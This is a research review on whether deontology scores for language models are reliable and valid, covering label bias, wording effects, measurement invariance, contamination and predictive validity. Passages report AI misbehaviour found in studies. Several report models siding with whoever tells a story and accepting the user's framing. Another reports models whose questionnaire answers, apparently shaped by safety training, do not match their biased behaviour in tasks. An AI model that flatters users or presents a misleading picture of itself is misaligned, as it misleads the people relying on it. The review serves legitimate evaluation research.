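Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B chose (B) in almost all its valid answers, and its apparent moral preferences became nearly the reverse of what they had been.

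A model that always chose (B) appeared to have moral preferences because Takemoto's program had distributed the features of the scenarios unevenly between the two labels. In scenarios that varied the number of people, one label went with the larger group about three times as often as the other did. In scenarios about whether the car should swerve, one label always went with action and the other with inaction. A model that always picked the same label would therefore get an extreme score for or against intervening, which a researcher might mistake for a view about doing and allowing harm.

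Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions swapped the options or their labels, and others changed punctuation or asked for the answer slightly differently. The table shows how often a model's valid answers differed from its answers to the original prompt, and how often it gave the same answer to all 16 versions.

| Model | Changed with "Case" labels | Changed with "(A)/(B)" labels | Same in all 16 |
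|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Mistral's answers changed in only 10 per cent of cases when Oh and Demberg swapped the labels, but in 78 per cent when they swapped the scenarios. This looks more like a preference for a position than for a label, since a model that usually chose the first option, or usually chose the second, would produce this pattern. Oh and Demberg attribute it to a preference for a label.

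Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. This conclusion is too strong for the largest model, because giving the same answer 16 times is a demanding standard. If people had an independent 14 per cent chance of switching sides on each of 15 further occasions, they would match their first answer every time in only about 10 per cent of cases (0.86¹⁵), slightly less often than Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison is rough, since people had a week between sessions and their labels stayed the same, but a low figure in the last column isn't enough to show that a respondent can't reason.

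The experiment also used a temperature of 0.6, and the 16 versions did not include a plain repetition of the original prompt. Some of the changes may therefore have come from random sampling rather than the new wording. One version asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which is arguably a different question. Even with these limitations, the smaller models' answers clearly depended on labels or positions. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

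### Wording, dates and languages

Himmelreich's replication of the trolley study tested a few wording changes in more detail. The original prompt says "You know the Trolley Problem" and asks "Should I pull the lever?" One version reverses the order of "Yes or No", another describes the scenario in full, and a third asks whether the act is morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for some of the models.

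| Model and case | Original | Reversed order | Full description | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| o3, switch | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

GPT-4o's refusal to push the man was completely stable, while its answer about the lever ranged from 14 to 100 per cent. A model's stability thus depends on the question, and a single figure for the whole model would hide this. Himmelreich attributes the low figures for the lever to the phrase "Should I...?", which asks for advice, but the full description apparently kept that phrase and still produced 100 per cent. Naming the famous problem instead of describing it may have mattered as much.

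GPT-4o-mini's 92 per cent is also hard to interpret. It may reflect a distinction between what is permissible and what one should do. But in the switch case, the model answered "yes" even to a prompt that had reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so the figure may simply reflect a bias towards answering "yes".

The answers also changed with the date. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had found 41.5 per cent "yes" for the lever. With the same prompt and the same dated version of GPT-4o, Himmelreich got 30 per cent on 5 March 2026 and 14 per cent on 14 March. His first figure came from 1,000 answers and had a sampling error of only about three percentage points. The second came from just 100, but a fall of 16 points is still unlikely to be chance. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. He had not recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each answer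 to identify the configuration behind it, and he recommends that researchers do so.

There is less evidence on language. Didenko and colleagues gave 11 models the same cultural-value scenarios in English and Russian. The models ranked in roughly the same order across languages, temperatures, topics and assigned roles, even though changing these conditions could move scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale. If the same is true of deontology, researchers could rank models by how deontological they are more confidently than they could call any one of them deontological. However, the scenarios did not concern duties, and translators of a deontology scale would also have to deal with words such as "should" and "must", which don't have exact equivalents in every language.

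### When "no" looks like a principle

A consistent bias can make a model look like a deontologist, whereas random instability makes its score noisy. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set an action's consequences against a moral rule. The models, which included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, either gave advice or imitated a participant. In the dilemmas about rules, they favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

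A second experiment, with 490 people, found the same preference for inaction. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share. Rephrasing a question could therefore change what these models recommended even when the physical act stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, these patterns appeared across different prompting methods and types of dilemma.

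In Transplant, a bias toward inaction or toward the word "no" would look like deontology. If the question is "Should the surgeon operate?", a model with either bias will answer "no" and be scored as deontological. Asking "Should the surgeon leave the healthy man alone?" separates the two biases, because a model biased toward inaction should now answer "yes", while one biased toward "no" should still answer "no". But a deontologist would also answer "yes", so the researcher still needs cases in which duty requires action, as in the CNI dilemmas, to distinguish deontology from a bias toward inaction.

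### A worked example of counterbalancing

Counterbalancing means arranging a test so that a bias raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount. A model might answer "no" to 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, whatever they are about. If a researcher gives it 20 questions like "May Anna break her promise if this would raise more money for charity?" and counts "no" as the deontological answer, the model scores 80 per cent.

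The researcher then rewrites ten of the questions in the form "Must Anna keep her promise, even if breaking it would raise more money for charity?" For these, "yes" is the deontological answer. The model now gives eight deontological answers to the ten unchanged questions and two to the ten rewritten ones, so it scores 50 per cent.

If a is the percentage of deontological answers when "no" counts as deontological, and b is the percentage when "yes" does, the balanced score is (a + b) / 2 and the bias towards "no" is (a − b) / 2.

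| Respondent | a | b | Balanced score | Bias towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that says "no" 80% of the time | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Deontologist without the bias | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Deontologist with the bias | 95 | 65 | 80 | 15 |

A researcher who used only the first kind of question could not tell the first two respondents apart. The Greatest Good Benchmark's reversed answer scales serve a similar purpose for ratings from 1 to 7.

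A balanced score of 50 is still ambiguous, because a follower of Ross might also keep half of these promises and break the other half, depending on how much good the money would do. The researcher can distinguish such a follower from the model by asking both questions about every promise. The follower of Ross should give consistent answers, either "no" and "yes" or "yes" and "no". If the model's answers are independent of each other, only 32 per cent of pairs will be consistent (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). In 64 per cent, the model will say both that Anna may not break the promise and that she doesn't have to keep it.

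### The effect of "must" and "should"

Single words can also influence models' answers. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences and asked models whether the result was "deontic", meaning that it expressed an obligation. They took 445 sentences each from the deontology and commonsense morality sections of the ETHICS benchmark, and treated the commonsense sentences as containing no obligation.

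GPT-4o classified 2 per cent of the commonsense sentences as deontic without words such as "must" and "have to", and 98 per cent with them. Averaged over the models, "must" had the strongest effect (86 per cent) and "have to" the weakest (64 per cent). The words affected people too, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of obligation in these sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

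Some of these answers may be correct. In linguistics, "deontic" describes sentences about what someone must or may do, so "You must take an umbrella" can reasonably be called deontic even though nobody has a moral duty to carry one. Park and colleagues also count "deontic" answers for sentences with "must not" as part of the effect, but a prohibition plainly is deontic. When they asked instead whether a sentence required compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost never said yes for the commonsense sentences, with or without the added words. Other models' answers still depended on the keywords.

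The added words also had no consistent effect on the models' answers in 110 scenarios about whether an obligation still applied to someone who could not fulfil it. A model can therefore readily classify a sentence as an obligation even though the word "must" does not determine its answers about what someone should do.

The result is still a reason for caution about statement scales, which are full of such words. One EPQ-5 item, for example, is that an action that could harm an innocent person "should not be done". Park and colleagues did not test whether "should" makes models *agree* with such items, but a researcher could do so by adding such words to utilitarian items as well, as in "We must maximise happiness". If "must" raised a model's agreement with that item as much as with "We must keep our promises", the model would be responding to the word rather than the duty.

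### Are conflicting duties inconsistent?

Checks of repeated answers usually compare only the final choices. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions in models' reasoning. They wrote four scenarios and, for each scenario, three prompts each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Three fairly small models answered all 36 prompts. Gemini-based software and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The researchers compared, in pairs, each model's three answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

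For deontology, the researchers found conflicts in nine of the 36 pairs (25 per cent). Seven of the nine came from a single scenario, in which someone comforts a dying mother with dementia by saying that her dead husband is at the shop. Two of the scenarios produced no conflicts, so the overall rate depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose.

The scenario about the mother involves two duties, and the prompts emphasised different ones. One prompt described the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both then asked "Is this morally correct?", so the first question was about lying and the second about telling the truth. Llama 3.1 8B answered the first by saying that the lie could be a justifiable act of compassion. It answered the second by saying that one must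 weigh honesty against the harm of telling her.

A follower of Ross could give both replies without contradiction. The child has a prima facie duty to be truthful and another to spare the mother pain, and must decide which is weightier. "There is a duty to tell the truth" and "there is a duty not to tell the truth" can both be true as long as each duty can give way. In standard deontic logic, they contradict each other only as final verdicts about what to do, all things considered. Kant denied that genuine obligations can conflict, so he would be less willing to accept both replies. A translation into logic therefore has to mark whether each duty is prima facie or final before software can check for contradictions.

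The conflict that Nokhiz and colleagues describe between these two replies isn't a contradiction of either kind. They translate the first as saying that the lie's moral correctness is equivalent to considering motives and consequences, and the second as making it equivalent to an obligation to weigh honesty against harm. They object that these two conditions don't mean the same thing. That is true, but two statements can set different conditions for the same verdict without contradicting each other. Besides, the model said only that correctness "depends on" these considerations, which is a weaker claim than equivalence.

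Logical translation could still be useful in a stricter design, in which the researcher asks for a final verdict on the same act each time, varies only the wording, and counts a conflict only when one answer permits what another forbids. The model could then weigh duties differently from one answer to the next without being marked inconsistent, unless its verdict also changed.

### A minimum reliability report

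A study that gives a model a deontology score should report at least the following checks.

| Possible source of change | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ask each prompt five times at the model's normal temperature | How often the answers agree |
| Wording | Use three wordings that reviewers judge equivalent | The score for each wording |
| Order and labels | Swap the options, and change any labels | How often the choice follows a position or label |
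| Preference for "yes" or "no" | Ask each question in both forms | The scores for both forms, and how often the answers match |
| Preference for inaction | Include duties to act as well as duties to refrain | A separate score for each |
| Refusals | Count them separately | The number for each item and wording |
| Updates | Repeat the test on another date | The dates, exact version, settings and configuration code |
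| Language | Add a checked translation if the conclusions go beyond one language | The score in each language |

Testing whether a model's answers are stable needn't be expensive. With 30 cases, two forms of each question, three wordings, two orders, five repeats and two dates, a model has to give 3,600 short answers. Himmelreich collected 2,000 answers from each model for two dilemmas with a single wording.

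Researchers should calculate uncertainty from the differences between cases and between wordings, since the five repeats are not independent evidence. They should report the range of scores as well as the average. If a model averages 70 but scores between 40 and 90 depending on the wording, it may be fair to call it more deontological than a model that scores lower on every wording, but not to say that it gives deontological answers 70 per cent of the time.

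## Does a score mean the same in a model as in a person?

A model could pass all those checks and still get a score that means something different from a person's. Suppose a teacher and a chatbot both average 4.2 out of 5 on Robinson's deontological items. The teacher's average probably reflects her beliefs about how people may treat one another. The chatbot's may reflect something similar, or just a tendency to agree with high-minded sentences.

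### The case for a common yardstick

A human scale is backed by theory and years of data, which a new test for models would lack. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) describe this advantage in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* before testing three such scales. If the scores also predicted what models do, a short questionnaire could replace benchmarks that cost far more to run. Using the same scale for models and people also puts a model's score in context. An average of 4.2 is hard to interpret by itself, but easier when compared with the 3.46 that Teichmann and colleagues found in Germany.

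Human scales might suit language models in particular, because the models learned from human writing. People who write that promises are sacred probably also tend to write that lying is wrong, and a model that has learned such patterns may give answers that correlate as people's do. Jung and colleagues cite a study that found a personality test highly reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Researchers also routinely give a scale to people unlike those who first answered it, such as speakers of another language, and then check whether it still works. On this view, they can do the same with language models, even though models are unusually different from the original respondents.

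### Why validation in people may not carry over

The opposing view is that a score could mean something different for a new kind of respondent. A model might agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety involves a self that persists through time and a body that threats can harm. Lin points out in his review that nobody has established that current models have either.

The problem is less extreme for deontology than for anxiety, because accepting a principle doesn't require bodily symptoms such as a racing heart. A model that consistently advises against breaking promises does something quite like applying a principle. But some items presuppose more than applying a principle. Respondents who say they try to keep every moral rule are describing a history of effort, and a model given each item in a new conversation has no such history to report.

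Lin compares giving a model a human scale to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer gives a steady reading at the top of its range, but the reading reveals little about the water. If a model completely agreed with all five of Robinson's items every time, its score would be as steady and as hard to interpret.

### Measurement invariance, step by step

Whether two groups' scores are comparable is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have a standard way to test it. They assume that a person's expected answer to item i depends on the trait as follows:

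expected answer = τᵢ + λᵢη

Here η is the strength of the trait, a deontological tendency. The loading λᵢ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τᵢ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and we can set zero at the human average.

The test has three steps, each stricter than the one before:

1. *Configural invariance* requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups. If Robinson's items form one factor in people but split into harm and rules in models, a single total doesn't describe the same thing in both.
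2. *Metric invariance* also requires equal loadings, so that a given change in the trait moves the answers by the same amount.
3. *Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts, so that a person and a model with the same level of the trait have the same expected answer.

Researchers usually fit a factor model to both groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and finally forcing the intercepts to be equal too. If the fit gets much worse when the loadings are made equal, the groups differ in their loadings, and likewise for the intercepts. The table shows why the last two steps matter, using invented figures for an item about keeping promises.

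| Respondents | Intercept | Loading | Answer when the trait is 0 | Answer when the trait is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Models with a weaker loading | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Models with a higher intercept | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

If the loading is weaker in a model than in people, the model could have a strong deontological tendency that barely affects its answers. If the intercept is higher, the model answers 4 when its tendency is no stronger than the average person's, so it scores like a strongly deontological person.

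Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordered categories rather than true quantities, so researchers often replace intercepts with thresholds, the levels of the trait at which respondents move from one answer to the next. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) requires scalar or threshold invariance before comparing the average scores of people and models, and adds that comparisons between different models may need it too. The Greatest Good Benchmark's comparison of GPT-4 with ordinary people therefore makes the strong assumption that this invariance holds.

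Deontology scales could fail at the first step, configural invariance. Robinson's items grouped differently in younger and older Greeks, who are presumably more like each other than like a chatbot. Lin also cites a study of models' answers to personality tests, in which the factors mostly reflected whether an item was scored forwards or backwards, not its content. He treats such a result as a strong sign that configural invariance fails, although it could also mean that self-report questions are the wrong format for models.

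Passing all three steps would not guarantee that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the trait. If Robinson's five deontological items have equal loadings and post-training makes a model agree half a point more with each, the analysis cannot distinguish this shift from a real difference in the trait, because none of the items is reverse-scored.

### Models are not a sample of people

Invariance tests need two groups of individuals, and it isn't clear what counts as an individual when the respondents are language models. One option is to treat repeated runs of one model as individuals. Suppose a researcher gives a model each of Robinson's five items 1,000 times, using a new conversation for every answer. The answers to an item vary only because of random sampling, so a high answer to one item doesn't predict a high answer to another. Cronbach's alpha will be about zero, even if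 the model agrees with all five items nearly every time.

If the five items share a conversation, alpha may be high only because earlier answers influence later ones. Neither figure measures differences between individuals, and Lin's review warns against counting 1,000 runs as 1,000 participants.

Another option is to treat each model as one individual, as Jung and colleagues do. But models are closely related to one another. Of the 17 models in their study, 16 came from four companies, and several were different sizes of the same model. Jung and colleagues left out alpha and factor analysis because nobody knows which differences between models should count as individual differences.

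A researcher can also create a population by telling one model to answer the questionnaire in the role of many different characters. The results then depend on which characters the researcher chooses. If half are devout and strict and the other half are easy-going, the answers may well produce a clear factor for respect for rules because the researcher built that difference into the characters.

### When a model has seen the scale before

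Published scales appear in articles, theses and online catalogues, so a model may have seen the items during training, a problem called contamination. Personality items, for example, appear word for word in text collected from the web. A model could repeat answers it associates with a familiar item, and researchers could mistake this for a trait.

Contamination can affect the structure of the answers as well as their level. An article about a deontology scale usually explains which items belong together, and a model that has learned from it may group them in the same way. If the model's factors matched the human ones, that would then be weaker evidence of configural invariance than it seems. Lin notes in a review that models can answer familiar inventories very coherently, but that this coherence can disappear when the wording or context is less familiar.

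False-belief puzzles test whether someone understands that another person is mistaken. According to Lin's workflow, GPT-4's accuracy on one variant fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. This suggests that the model's success depended on familiar details, though it doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original puzzle.

Lin recommends rewriting published items before giving them to models, and comparing several versions. But the published human averages come from the old wording, so people have to answer the new version too. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5 to reword their items, corrected the results by hand, and gave both versions to 150 Americans as well as to the models. Most models changed their answers about as often as people did, which is evidence against simple recall of exact sentences, and weaker evidence against contamination by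 close paraphrases.

### A test of three human scales

Jung and colleagues' study is one of the more thorough tests of whether human scales work on models. It used the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. None of these measures deontology, but the Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes "It can never be right to kill a human being", which would fit easily among Robinson's items.

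The models' answers stayed largely consistent after rewording and after a change from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?", but not when the order of the options was reversed. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items, close to the roughly 17 per cent expected from picking at random among six options.

The researchers then tested *convergent validity* by checking for three correlations that earlier studies of people had led them to expect. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (0.47). Those that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and those that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Jung and colleagues say this confirms the expected relationships in models. Their conclusion is rather too confident, because none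 of the three correlations reaches the size of about 0.48 needed for significance in the usual two-sided test with 17 respondents.

The final check was *ecological validity*, meaning whether the scores matched what the models did in realistic tasks. For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men of the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. For racism, the model recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, it gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld values such as care or loyalty.

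The models' questionnaire scores did not match their behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to do worse in the tasks. The other correlations were at best weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questionnaire items trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

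People who score high on sexism scales tend to judge female job applicants more harshly. The mismatch between models' scores and their letters therefore suggests that the score means something different in models, even if counting words in letters measures a different thing from agreement with sexist statements. A deontology scale could have the same problem. "Causing someone harm is never morally justified" is as blunt as the sexism items, and a model may have learned to endorse it without giving harm much weight when it plans redundancies.

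### One dimension behind many scores

A score may also reflect something largely unrelated to the questionnaire's subject. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, empathy and values, and calculated one score per questionnaire for each model. The single dimension that best captured the differences between models accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

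Plisiecki and colleagues call this the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. When they told the models to answer as a typical human would, the models disagreed less on many items. A score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the dimension. Three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, also rated several properties of 289 items. Models at the high end of the dimension agreed more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. The ratings explained only 22 per cent of the variation between items.

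The figure of 47.1 per cent also needs some care, because Plisiecki and colleagues weighted each questionnaire's items by the main factor in the models' answers instead of using the normal scoring. This weighting probably favours any tendency that affects answers to all the questionnaires. The study also had no human sample for comparison, and general tendencies such as distress or a wish to look good affect people's answers across questionnaires too.

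None of the 45 questionnaires was a deontology scale, so the implications for deontology must be inferred. Items that describe the respondent, such as trying to keep every moral rule, seem more prone to this problem than general claims such as "Some rules should never be broken". The item most strongly linked to the dimension was "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion" (0.83), which sounds like the firmness expected of an absolutist. Social desirability could affect both kinds of item, since keeping rules and condemning torture both look good.

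A researcher could check for socially desirable answers by giving the models a social desirability questionnaire along with the deontology scale, then asking them to answer both again as a typical human. If social desirability scores predicted most of the differences in deontology scores, the deontology scores would add little information.

### The same verdict on different grounds

People and models can give the same verdict on different grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark, including 100 from the deontology section, where each item pairs a request with an excuse. Three people and seven models judged each item. For the deontology items, they judged whether the excuse was reasonable and then classified it as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong.

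On the deontology items, the three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority human verdict 88 to 94 per cent of the time, but their classifications were much less similar to people's. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0 per cent for the commercial models and 55.8 per cent for the four open ones).

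In one item, someone says they don't need to pay at a toll booth because they stole the car. Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong. This difference is partly due to the categories, because stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll, and respondents could choose only one. In a more revealing item, someone says they don't need to walk the dog because they walked it yesterday. All three people called this irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, even though having walked a dog isn't wrong.

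People and models could also select the moral principles involved from a list based largely on Ross's duties. For the deontology items, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9 per cent). Models chose it much less often and put more emphasis on harm, respect and justice. The next table shows how much respondents agreed. For principles, agreement is the number of principles that both respondents in a pair chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

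| Comparison | Classification of the excuse | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Between commercial models | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Between people and models | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The models agreed with people about principles almost as much as people agreed with one another, so the low figure of 0.24 isn't good evidence that models reason differently. The models' systematic preference for "morally wrong" is better evidence. But all the judgments came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, and a different group might have used the categories differently.

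A verdict alone can't show which principle a respondent used, because many principles give the same answer in a limited set of cases. Suppose one respondent rejects excuses that have no bearing on the duty, and another rejects excuses that mention wrongdoing. Both reject the thief's excuse at the toll booth. If the driver instead said, "No, because I gave blood this morning", the first respondent would reject the excuse but the second might not. A test containing only bad excuses that mention wrongdoing would give them the same score.

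Machidon and colleagues compared only the reasons that models *give*. Changing one feature of a case at a time, as with the blood donor, shows more directly which features affect the verdict.

### Consistent but easily led

More consistent answers do not necessarily make a model's scores more meaningful. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for those it judged better. Its answers also became more consistent, although the training did not reward consistency.

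| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to the order of the options, but no better at resisting the user's influence. When the two sides of a quarrel each told their own version, it still often agreed with both. A larger model that checked the answers confirmed that the smaller one had become more likely to accept the user's framing. The study trained one small model, with a single run of each version, so larger models may behave differently.

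The training also changed the model's style. The model used "must" and "should" more often, partly because its answers were longer, and its pronouncements became firmer by about the same amount whichever ethical theory the prompt assigned. When the prompt assigned Kant's theory, the trained model used specifically Kantian vocabulary less often than before. A grader who took firm talk of obligation as a sign of deontology could have given the trained model a higher score, even though it had not become more Kantian.

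Researchers measuring deontology should therefore vary who asks the question as well as how the options appear. If Anna breaks a promise to Ben, a model that applies a principle about promises should reach the same verdict whether Anna or Ben tells the story.

### Scores as summaries of output

A score can still be useful even if it doesn't show that a model has anything like a moral outlook. A company that wants a model to advise its customers may need to know how often the model recommends breaking a promise for a larger gain, and a score can measure that.

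A label such as "deontology score" may suggest that the score means the same in a model as in a person. Lin's workflow recommends naming a measure after the behaviour, such as "rate of rule-keeping answers". Researchers could call it "deontology-analogous" if they can explain which part of the human concept carries over. They should use the plain human name only if they have shown that the measure is equivalent.

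His dual-validity framework, which he sets out in full in the review, requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. It combines psychometrics, which is used to work out what a score means, with causal inference, which is used to judge whether a study has shown that one thing caused another. The table applies the framework to deontology.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model gave rule-keeping answers to 70 per cent of these questions | Accurate scoring, and a record of the prompts, model version and date |
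| The model tends to favour rules | Items that cover various duties, stable answers across wordings, a coherent structure, and expected relations with other measures |
| The model is more deontological than the average person | All of the above, people who answered the same items, and scalar or threshold invariance |
| The model can stand in for people in research on deontology | The above, and the same spread of answers and correlations as in a specified human population |
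| The model reasons as human deontologists do | The above, and experiments on the model's internal workings that show the same kind of process producing its answers |
| Safety training made the model more deontological | A sound measure, and a comparison in which only the training differs |

A researcher who can't establish invariance can still compare patterns instead of averages. For example, people and models could rate how wrong it is to break a promise for a small gain and for a large one. If a model rates everything half a point higher than people do, subtracting its rating for one case from its rating for the other removes that bias. The size of the difference may still not be comparable between people and models, because the loadings may differ. But if people object less to breaking the promise when the gain is larger and the model's rating doesn't change, they really do respond differently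 to the size of the gain.

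## Do scores predict what people and models do?

A company choosing a chatbot to handle its customers' money mainly wants to know whether a model with a high deontology score will refuse to mislead a customer when a lie would be profitable. It may not care whether the score means the same thing for a model as for a person. Testing the score's predictive validity requires comparing it with conduct outside the test.

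### Why principles and conduct come apart

Suppose Maria strongly agrees on a questionnaire that people must keep their promises. A month later, she promises to help a friend move house and doesn't turn up. Perhaps she agrees with any statement that sounds high-minded. Perhaps she accepts the principle but lacked the willpower to act on it, and stayed in bed feeling guilty. Or her father may have had a heart attack that morning, in which case a follower of Ross would say that she did the right thing. Only the first explanation suggests that the test mismeasured her principles.

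Asking Maria whether she acted wrongly would help separate the second explanation from the third. This works less well for language models, whose explanations after a decision can differ from their reasoning before it. It is also unclear whether models have anything like weakness of will. A change of situation is a more likely cause of a gap between a model's answers and its behaviour, because a model answering a questionnaire gets one short question, while a model at work also has a company's instructions, a long conversation and tools to use.

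Even a good test will predict a single act poorly, because single acts depend on so much else. The highest correlation one can expect is

maximum correlation = √(reliability of the test × reliability of the conduct measure)

The retest reliability of Robinson's deontological items was about 0.77 for a single administration. If observing whether someone keeps one promise has a reliability of 0.3 as a measure of how they generally behave, its correlation with the questionnaire score cannot exceed 0.48. Averaging ten such observations raises the reliability to 0.81 and the limit to 0.79. A study that observes one act per person can therefore find a very weak correlation even when the score is useful for predicting how people generally behave.

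### Business scholars and a difficult client

Fink and colleagues asked business scholars to imagine a client who wanted unwelcome results left out of a report. About two-thirds rated their likelihood of complying at 1 or 2 out of 6, and 17 per cent rated it at 4 or more. After adjusting for career stage, funding and other differences, each extra point for deontological reasons multiplied the odds of being in the more willing group by 0.23, while each extra point for consequentialist reasons multiplied them by 2.33. For a scholar with a 17 per cent chance of being in that group, one more point for deontological reasons would lower the chance to about 4.5 per cent, and one more point for consequentialist reasons would raise it to about 32 per cent.

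Fink and colleagues had expected both kinds of reason to discourage misconduct, since a scholar who thinks about consequences should worry about retractions and a ruined reputation. They suggest that the immediate gains outweighed these risks. Consistent with this, the link between consequentialist reasons and willingness to comply was stronger among scholars who felt more competition at work. But the consequentialist items mention the "best net value" without specifying for whom. An ambitious scholar might count only the next grant and leave out the harm to everyone who relied on the misleading report, which a utilitarian would include. The study may therefore have measured self-interest more than consequentialism.

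The scholars gave their reasons after choosing, and nobody suppressed any real results. Fink and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 35 per cent of researchers let industry partners delete content from reports, about twice the share of their own sample that seemed willing to comply. The two studies asked different people different questions, but the gap is a reason to doubt that people act as they say they would. Fink and colleagues also offered a game-like version of the survey, which they thought would reduce the wish to look good, and found no significant difference in the main answers. This is only modest reassurance, because people were describing themselves in both versions.

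### A choice that seemed real

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared answers to hypothetical dilemmas with a choice that people believed was real. Participants saw a cage with five mice and another with one. They were told that the five mice would soon receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock unless the participants pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The mice never actually received a shock.

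In this situation, 84 per cent of participants pressed the button. Among people who only imagined the same choice, 66 per cent said they would press it, so refusal was about twice as common as in the laboratory. Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision.

This is a serious problem for using sacrificial dilemmas to forecast behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against deontology scores in general. Pressing the button resembles turning the trolley, which many deontologists permit, so the choice does not separate them well from utilitarians. The uneven split also limits the correlation, because normally distributed test scores cannot correlate above about 0.66 with a single choice that divides people 84 to 16, even if the test ranks everyone perfectly. A better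 study would observe several choices, including some on which deontologists and utilitarians should clearly disagree.

### Philosophy Bench

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026) comes closer to measuring what language models do, because it gives them tasks instead of asking for their opinions. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, the benchmark has 100 everyday scenarios with an ethical complication. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor tries to bypass a cancer study's protocol to enrol a minor. The benchmark measures whether a model's responses lean towards duties or outcomes.

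Anthropic's recent Claude models were the most deontological. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would break a deontological principle. Claude models differed most from the others on honesty, and often refused a task rather than lie. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had the lowest error rate, at 12.8 per cent, but mostly avoided moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted.

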